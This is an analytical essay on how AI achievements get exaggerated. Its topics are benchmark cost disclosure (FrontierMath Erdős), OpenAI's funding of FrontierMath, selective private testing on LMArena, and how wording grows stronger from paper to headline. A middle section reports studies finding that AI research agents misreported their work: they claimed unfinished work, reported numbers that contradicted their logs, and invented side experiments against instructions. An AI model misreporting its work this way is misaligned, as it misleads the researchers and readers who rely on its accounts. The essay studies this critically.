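Epoch AI's next benchmark addressed the lack of information about failed attempts. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also said that developers often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) started from these complaints in *FrontierMath Erdős* and added that nobody was systematically comparing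 different models on the same problems.

Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then listed as open on his Erdős website. He had criticised the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark because many were obscure and turned out to be easy. For this list, he included only problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He admits that the list reflects his own taste, and seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, one of his favourite topics.

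A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI published the harness. A program called Comparator checks each submission and rejects any proof that changes the statement, adds an axiom or redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial.

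A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Astra solved a third problem in the same run, but OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the harness had counted only about half the true cost. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of the third solution as $405, so they removed it from the score. They did this even though the solution would have made a striking headline, since it disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

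They also made further attempts with larger budgets and reported them separately:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Leaving out the failures makes each success look cheap. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The benchmark run alone cost about $10,000 per problem solved.

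With two successes in 68, the standard error is about two percentage points, so 3% against 0% would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another. The evidence is stronger here because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, so its two successes were not lucky runs. Another model that was equally good at those problems would probably have solved at least one of them.

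Epoch AI warned at the launch that the benchmark may understate what models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. It also cautioned that later models may have seen published solutions during training, and that success on Erdős problems may not carry over to the rest of mathematics. It described results of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

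By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. The earlier 3% was an accurate score for one model on one budget, but it poorly predicted how many of the problems would still be open two months later.

### Who owned the original FrontierMath

Epoch AI's reputation for openness came partly from an earlier failure to disclose who funded a benchmark. In November 2024 it announced the original FrontierMath, the collection of hard problems with short answers, without mentioning OpenAI, which had funded it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only after OpenAI announced the following month that its model o3 had scored about 25%.

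Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly and had asked for it before the November announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Many of them did not know, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

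A company that owns a test hasn't necessarily trained on it, but holding back some solutions from the company lets evaluators look for signs that it did. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems whose solutions were held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second in Tiers 1 to 3, and 25% and 55% in Tier 4, the hardest. If access to the solutions had helped, the model should have done worse on the second group both times. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. But only 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had held-back solutions, so the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, and the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage.

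Early readers also overestimated what the 25% score meant. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former Olympiad medallist recalls being "really freaked out" by it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician and the benchmark's main developer, was shocked too and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After human checking, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, as Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports. The faulty problems had therefore made models look weaker than they were, probably because the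 answer key marked some correct answers wrong. Absolute percentages from before June 2026 are no longer reliable, though comparisons between models from that period are still mostly valid.

In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". OpenAI should have disclosed in that sentence that it paid for the benchmark, but its access to some of the solutions can't explain the score. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so 98% allows for only one failure, and in March OpenAI lacked the solutions to 20 of the 48 problems then in use. If the score covers the whole private set and Epoch AI still withholds a similar share of the solutions, Astra must have solved nearly all the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

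### Private testing on LMArena

A visitor to LMArena types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million LMArena contests published by Singh, Nan and colleagues in April 2025, found that the site let some large developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

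The data are valuable because they show what visitors ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mixture with a large share of LMArena data. Its win rate on a test resembling LMArena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model showed no such gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. This suggests that a developer can climb the ranking without improving its model much in other ways. Many of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. However, LMArena did not deny the private testing.

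LMArena replied that it had described its policy publicly, that any developer could submit versions for testing, and that everyone benefits when developers release the version people prefer. It disputed some of the figures and argued that choosing the best of several versions has little lasting effect, because a released model keeps collecting new votes.

The reply is right about luck. After *N* votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√*N* points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then be rated about 13 points too high on average, enough to raise its expected win rate against an equally strong opponent from 50% to 52%. New votes would gradually remove that bonus, but not the advantage of a version the developer had tuned to please LMArena's visitors, since the new votes come from the same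 kind of visitor.

Such tuning had already produced a misleading ranking for Llama 4. Meta advertised second place on LMArena for an "experimental" version of its Maverick model that it had optimised for conversation. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the high-scoring version was customised. It also released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and tightened its leaderboard policies. After the study, LMArena agreed to revise how it chooses which models to show, but it refused to publish scores for unreleased versions, saying the public can't use them. Without those scores, or at least the number of versions tested, readers can't correct for the selection.

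LMArena began as a university project. In May 2025 it announced $100 million in funding, and it later began selling evaluations to companies. It now earns money from some of the developers it ranks.

### Whether platforms restrain inflation

Epoch AI has similar conflicts of interest. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to its open problems, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor about any success. The published terms don't require buyers to report failures, so a company could try every problem many times in private and the public would hear only about the ones it solved. Epoch AI partly remedies this by running new models on the whole list and publishing the results. For example, when it announced GPT-5.4 Pro's record on the older benchmark, it said in the same post that the model had solved none of the open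 problems in its first evaluation.

That post also reported that the model seemed to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. The solution still counted, but the model had probably skipped much of the intended work. OpenAI had given Epoch AI early access to the model. A platform might fear losing such access, so it is encouraging that Epoch AI's staff published these awkward details.

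Simple labels help too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* marks most of its scores as self-reported and separates them from those ARC Prize has verified. The main results also distinguish between two harnesses. EinsteinArena could similarly show, beside each score, the size of the improvement, who held the previous record and how hard anyone had tried to beat it.

The evidence suggests that platforms restrain inflated claims when they fix the problems, grades and budget before the results come in, and encourage them when they count records or let developers choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark fixes all three in advance, whereas LMArena let developers test models privately and choose which scores to publish. EinsteinArena's public verifier gives good evidence that most of its constructions are valid, and its 604-ball construction is a real advance, the biggest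 on that problem in years. But EinsteinArena's total of 11 records gives equal weight to that construction and to a change in the eighth significant figure.

Even a careful platform has little control over how others describe a result after publication. Epoch AI labeled a problem "moderately interesting" on its page before anyone had solved it, but a news site still called the solution a shocking breakthrough.

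## How wording grows stronger between the result and the reader

Most people learn about a scientific result only after it has been written up as a paper and then rewritten as a summary, a press release and a news story. Each version tends to be shorter than the last. Writers can easily cut the words that limit a claim, because the sentence still reads well without them. AI models now write some of these versions too.

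In this invented example, a laboratory tests a compound that an AI model picked:

| Stage | Wording | What got lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory record | In two of three runs, compound 17, which the model chose from a chemist's list of 40, slowed the growth of one line of mouse tumour cells by about 18% over two days. | |
| Write-up | Compound 17, which the model chose, slowed the growth of mouse tumour cells by 18%. | The failed run, the chemist's list, "one line", "about", "over two days" |
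| Summary | Compound 17, chosen by AI, slows the growth of tumour cells. | The past tense, the size of the effect, "mouse" |
| Press release | AI discovers compound that slows tumour growth | "Cells"; "chosen" became "discovers" |
| News headline | AI discovers cancer drug | "Slows"; the compound became a drug |
| Reader's conclusion | AI can discover cancer drugs. | The single case |

Each word of the write-up is defensible, but it leaves out the failed run and the chemist's help. The summary's present tense makes the result sound like a general fact about tumour cells. The press release is the first version that is plainly wrong, because nobody has given the compound to an animal with a tumour. It also implies that the compound is new, which nobody had checked.

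### The model's own write-up

An AI agent that carries out a project often also writes the first account of it, which can mislead if the agent ignored its own evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looks for ignored evidence in more than 25,000 agent runs across eight areas of science. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to work out the answer from evidence, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing what happens. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two harnesses.

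The researchers then had a model label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on. In 68% of these runs, the agent obtained evidence but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but designed no test for it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and it revised one because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

The last figure is easy to misread. An agent whose first hypothesis is right may never encounter contrary evidence, so it has nothing to revise. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* states that agents successfully used contradictory evidence "only 26 percent of the time". To support that wording, the team would have had to count only the runs in which such evidence appeared. The article does make another figure clearer by explaining that agents ignored evidence "at least once" in 68% of 619 tasks.

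Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the models tested. In a sample of 25 runs, its labels agreed with the experts' 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. A bigger limitation is that the models date from 2024 and 2025, but more recent evidence suggests the same conclusion. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence for the right answer from a dataset and ran its agents again. The agents registered the loss but often kept their answer, and Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit.

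Ríos-García and colleagues found that swapping one harness for the other made almost no difference to the agents' success, but both harnesses were ordinary ones. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a stricter protocol that requires an agent to record each belief and the evidence that changed it. An agent that only planned its work never did this unprompted. Such a record helps a reader check the reasoning, but an agent can still write down a change of mind that the evidence doesn't justify.

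*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A scientist who had worked on each original paper proposed the direction and set the conditions for success. GPT-6 Astra, itself one of the nine agents, then checked the 135 follow-ups against the agents' code and logs. It found at least one integrity failure in 114 of them (84%). In 90 the text didn't match the code, in 85 a reported number contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it hadn't done.

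Lee and colleagues write that these 114 papers "are not honest", which is stronger than their check supports. A paper failed if it missed any one of its roughly 18 criteria. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, about 40% of its papers would pass. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of its criteria, and 4 of its 15 papers still failed.

Many of the failures were small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published judgments and found papers that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The criteria meant to catch outright cheating, such as typing a result directly into the code, almost never detected it.

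The same researchers also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 without proper support, but 47 of those did appear in the agent's files, where they referred to something else. One agent had reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another had credited its own method with the baseline's score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong thing and seldom report numbers with no source.

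Their own control test makes this less certain. When they shifted reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the shifted values also matched something in the files, so an invented number would usually have a match too. For example, one paper gave an overhead factor of 1.57, and the only match was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The number could have been misplaced, or the match could be a coincidence.

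The overall failure rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism probably doesn't explain that lead.

People who read only a paper's text have little chance of noticing that its results don't match the underlying files. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 117 computer science papers written by three AI agents. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. An automatic reviewer given only the text scored Claude Code's papers at an average of 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59).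 When AI reviewers could also open the files, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points.

Telling the model not to invent anything doesn't fully solve the problem. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system whose papers included several side experiments it hadn't run, despite instructions to leave such experiments out. They appeared in the supporting analysis, where the report warns that human reviewers can easily overlook inventions, whereas a false main result would stand out.

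### From "was effective" to "is effective"

A summary of an accurate paper may still be inaccurate. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on abstracts and full articles from leading journals. They collected 4,900 summaries and recorded whether each one contained a broad conclusion where the original had a restricted one.

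A conclusion counted as broad if it gave advice, used the present tense, or was a *generic*, a statement about a whole category without a limit such as "some" or "75%". The title of Ríos-García and colleagues' paper is a generic that covers all AI scientists, although they tested agents built on three models.

Changing "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective" extends a claim about the patients in one trial to anyone who might take the treatment. One abstract reported that an operation for severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option", although surgeons can perform an operation successfully without helping the patient. Another study's conclusion covered two doses of a diabetes drug over 26 weeks, compared them with a placebo and mentioned that body mass index hadn't changed.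 LLaMA 3.3's summary left out those details and described the drug as effective and safe.

Some of the clearest results come from 100 medical abstracts, of which only 20% had a broad conclusion to begin with:

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | Broad conclusions after a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
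| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies backfired with every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Turning down the models' randomness setting made broad conclusions much rarer.

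For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also had summaries by human experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries drew significantly broader conclusions than the articles did, but the experts' summaries did not. In the abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee write that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations.

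This wording is itself too strong, because the figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio. The odds are the share of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the share without one:

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)]

If 20% of the experts' summaries had been broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models' share at about 55%, less than three times as high. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the shares grows as the shares rise. The researchers describe LLaMA 3.3's tendency to generalise as 39 times that of the original abstracts, but the table shows 89% against 20%, a difference that is still large but is about four and a half times.

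The experts were also writing for other doctors, who expect precision. A university press office might have written broader summaries, so the study doesn't show that people in general are more careful than models.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that an abstract is too narrow a standard for judging a summary. Researchers write abstracts cautiously but generalise freely in their discussion sections. People read summaries to find out what a result means, so he considers some broadening part of summarising. He accepts that the models loosen the original wording, but argues that the study can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

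Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad statements can be justified, and they didn't assess which ones were. But if the models were only paraphrasing loosely, they should narrow claims at about the same rate as they broaden them. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts (60%) and narrowed only 3 of the 20 broad ones (15%). The objection is also weaker for someone who reads only the summary, because they can't tell whether an inference came from the researchers or the model.

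All ten models are now out of date. The newer ones mostly did worse in the study, but that doesn't establish a trend. ChatGPT-4.5, for instance, wrote fewer broad conclusions than ChatGPT-4o. Grawitch tried the study's prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a single article, and the problem did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, while only 6% of the people did. Most people preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and so did DeepSeek-V3.1. This evidence is indirect, because a model may write differently when it summarises a paper than when it is asked to choose a wording.

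### Press releases and the news

Much of the exaggeration that journalists are often blamed for in science news is already in the press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the corresponding one in the journal article.

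| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last column shows that journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but far less than they seem to have passed on from press releases. If each release led to the same number of stories, about 39% of the stories would have overstated cause and effect (0.33 × 81% + 0.67 × 18%). Careful press releases could have cut that to 18% if the releases caused the difference. The study can't show that they did, because press officers and journalists may have each been tempted to exaggerate the same findings.

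Exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to make the news, according to 2 Minute Medicine's (2014) summary of the study, although press officers might fear that a cautious release will get no coverage.

Rachel Adams, Petroc Sumner and colleagues tested both points in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They edited some releases so that the headline and main claims matched the strength of the evidence, and added an explicit warning about cause and effect to others. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases for releases assigned to the first kind of edit, and in 52% for the rest. The gain was small partly because the final releases in the two groups differed less than planned. When the team instead grouped the releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% for releases that matched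 the evidence and 32% for those that did not. This second comparison is not randomised, so the true effect of a careful release probably lies between the two estimates. About 55% of releases got coverage, whether or not they were assigned to the edit.

According to the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings*, the physician and writer Ben Goldacre responded to the 2014 study by calling for journals to treat press releases as part of the scientific publication and to print criticism of them, as they do for papers.

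This would be harder to arrange for AI results. A university press release usually accompanies a paper that outside reviewers have read, and a journalist can compare the two. An AI company often publishes the result, the technical report and the announcement on the same day, and its staff also post about the result directly to the public. Kevin Weil's deleted post, for example, changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" with no journalist involved. We therefore can't use the British figures to estimate how often AI companies exaggerate. The finding that reporters tend to repeat claims as strongly as they receive them is more likely to apply to AI, since reporters have even less to compare those claims with.

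AI systems can now also turn papers into posters, videos and social media posts. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and warns that the material they produce can simplify results beyond what the evidence supports.

### What readers conclude

The French epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues have run randomised trials to test whether stronger wording changes what readers believe. For the first, published in 2014, they collected abstracts that put a favourable spin on cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit on the main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin and showed 300 cancer researchers one version or the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the original version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial. The confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect may have been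 very small. They also rated the trials as less rigorous, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem.

The effect was larger among patients and carers who read news stories. In three trials that Boutron and colleagues published in 2019, 900 people rated how likely a treatment was to help patients, again from 0 to 10. Those who read a story with spin gave ratings 1.7 to 2.3 points higher than those who read one without it. The difference was greatest for stories about randomised trials, where ratings averaged 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without.

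The researchers in those trials changed several things about each text at once, whereas Peters and colleagues isolated the effect of a few words. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote three versions of each: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek.

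On a five-point scale, people and models together rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points less widely applicable than generics, and hedged ones 0.30 points less. The past tense made conclusions slightly more credible, by 0.05 points, whereas hedging made them less credible, by 0.14. Changing "is" to "was" therefore makes a conclusion seem less broad, apparently without making it less credible. Hedging may have lowered credibility because of the word "might", which many participants called too vague in their comments. They thought "the study suggests" struck the right balance.

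Experts and laypeople also read the same words differently. Psychologists rated generics as less widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48. When the conclusion was in the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings by about half a point more than laypeople did. So when scientists carefully write "was", their colleagues notice it more than the public does. Scientists may also use generics among themselves without realising how broadly others will take them. Both models rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, which fits the models' tendency to write generics but doesn't prove that reading them broadly causes that tendency.

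Patients who read about a treatment may want it to work, whereas many people who read about AI already distrust the companies or fear the technology. Spin could affect them less, or even provoke disbelief. Boutron's participants also gave their ratings right after reading a single text, without seeing a rebuttal. In the Erdős case, Thomas Bloom publicly objected to Weil's post, and many people probably heard the claim and the correction together.

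The medical trials also measured something different from what matters most in AI announcements. Boutron and colleagues asked readers whether a treatment would help, and in the 2014 trial the correct answer was that nobody had shown it would. Many AI results are correct but exaggerated in how new they are, how much the AI did alone or how far they apply. An experiment on those exaggerations would have to ask, for instance, whether people who read "autonomously discovered" believe no human guided the work, or whether "CRISPR-like" makes them think an enzyme system can edit genes.

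## Which expertise is needed to judge which part of a claim

A careful reader may notice that an announcement has left out a "might", but usually needs an expert to tell whether a theorem is new or an enzyme works. An expert on one part of a claim is often a layperson on the next. For example, an engineer with the logs can count the prompts a proof took but may not know whether the theorem matters, which is a question for a number theorist.

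| Part of the claim | Who can judge it | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is correct | A specialist, or a proof checker plus someone who can read the formal statement | The full proof, or the Lean code with its definitions |
| A molecule or material does what the developer says | An experimentalist who uses the same technique | Raw data, controls and failed runs |
| The result is new | Specialists in the exact topic and in neighbouring fields | The argument itself, and time to search |
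| The result is important | Specialists with no stake in it | The result and the history of the problem |
| The AI did the work | Someone with the run logs | Prompts, failed attempts and human edits |
| One system beats another | A statistician | Every score, and how the developer chose the tests |
| The result holds more widely | A specialist for a theorem, a statistician for a score | The exact conditions, and how the developer chose the cases |

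### The first improvement in 56 years

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind called this "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". The claim would be false without the phrase "in this setting", and it takes a specialist to explain what that phrase means.

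Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. The method works on blocks because it never swaps the order of two factors. Blocks are themselves matrices, and for matrices AB and BA are usually different.

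If the entries are ordinary numbers, order doesn't matter, and there are other ways to save multiplications. Shmuel Winograd published this identity in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper:

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so they can be calculated once per row or column and reused. Each of the 16 entries needs two of the larger products, which makes 32 multiplications. The reusable products add 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 with a method that divides by 2, and *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) reaches 46 without the division.

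A specialist would therefore first ask whether the method works when the entries are blocks. Winograd's method doesn't, because multiplying out the brackets gives *b*₂*a*₂ instead of the required *a*₂*b*₂, which can differ when the entries are blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, so programmers can apply it to blocks within blocks and use it on large matrices.

| Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Coefficients |
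|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No | Whole numbers |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Yes | Whole numbers |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No | Fractions |
| AlphaTensor (DeepMind), 2022 | 47 | Yes | Only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Fractions |

The last row comes from *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025), which transforms AlphaEvolve's method into one that avoids complex numbers. A later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), improves the accuracy.

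"In this setting" means methods that work on blocks, in ordinary arithmetic. Strassen's count of 49 multiplications had stood there since 1969, but Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. Only a person who follows this small literature would know to look for it. Correctness is much easier to settle, since a program can confirm the method by checking 4,096 equations.

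The practical gain is small. Five rounds of the new method multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows using about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but additions take time too. Dumas and colleagues reduce the total for their version to about 7*n*^2.7925 operations for matrices with *n* rows, while the best known version of Strassen's method needs about 5*n*^2.8074. By these formulas, the new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have several billion rows. For matrices that large, theorists have known methods with lower exponents than either since the 1980s. AlphaEvolve did improve on a famous record, but a headline calling this a breakthrough in matrix multiplication would exaggerate.

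DeepMind's mathematicians disclosed a different limit on generality in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. For one problem, they told AlphaEvolve to find a construction that works for every whole number *n* but scored it only on perfect squares. The program it found was optimal for every perfect square but for only some of the other numbers.

### Even the right specialist can miss things

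In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems that the public list marked as open. One of them, number 397, was a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). An Olympiad coach might have recognised it sooner than a research mathematician.

The organisers of First Proof, a set of ten research problems from early 2026, tested their questions on language models to make sure that no answers were in circulation, but an online solution to one of them soon surfaced. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that the problem came from Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, who had overlooked a partial proof on his own website.

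Sometimes only one or two people can tell where an idea came from. After OpenAI's October release, Roman Sauer found that two of the solutions used a trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. He and Sabine Braun had recently used it in a paper, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems could not be further apart. A reader who knew only that the trick was already in print might have been less impressed.

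A result can also be important without being especially novel. OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the zeta function was a major advance at the time. Leech and colleagues wrote that its significance would be unprecedented if true, but noted that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

### How a valid proof can prove the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement matches the intended theorem. Xena gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse, because the checker will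 accept a proof of it.

Something similar happened with Erdős problem 124. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle found a proof in about six hours, and the first announcement presented it as the solution to a problem that had been open for nearly 30 years.

The problem concerns a few whole numbers *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power used at most once. In their 1996 paper, Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li did not allow the power *d*⁰ = 1 and required that the numbers have no common factor. They proved the result for 3, 4 and 7. The version that Aristotle proved allows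 1 and has a short proof.

We list all the powers in increasing order and take any power *x* after the opening 1s. For each *d*, the powers before *x* are 1, *d*, *d*² and so on, and they add up to (*p* − 1)/(*d* − 1), where *p* is the next power of *d*. Since *p* is at least *x*, this sum is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding these sums for all the *d*s gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So if the earlier powers can make every number up to their total, including *x* extends the range without leaving a gap. Repeating this step from the opening 1s covers every whole number.

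If 1 is not allowed, the smallest power is at least 3, so 1 and 2 cannot be formed and the argument cannot start. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, pointed out this difference between the versions. Erdős himself had posed the easier version that Aristotle proved, in 1997, apparently by leaving out a condition. The proof was correct but did not settle the harder conjecture from 1996, and someone had to read the old papers to find that out.

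Even reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. According to Xena, a recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Lean's standard library. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines of its code, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the most exotic groups. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. That makes sense for a complete list, because a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false, but a proof doesn't rule out errors that make a statement easier to prove.

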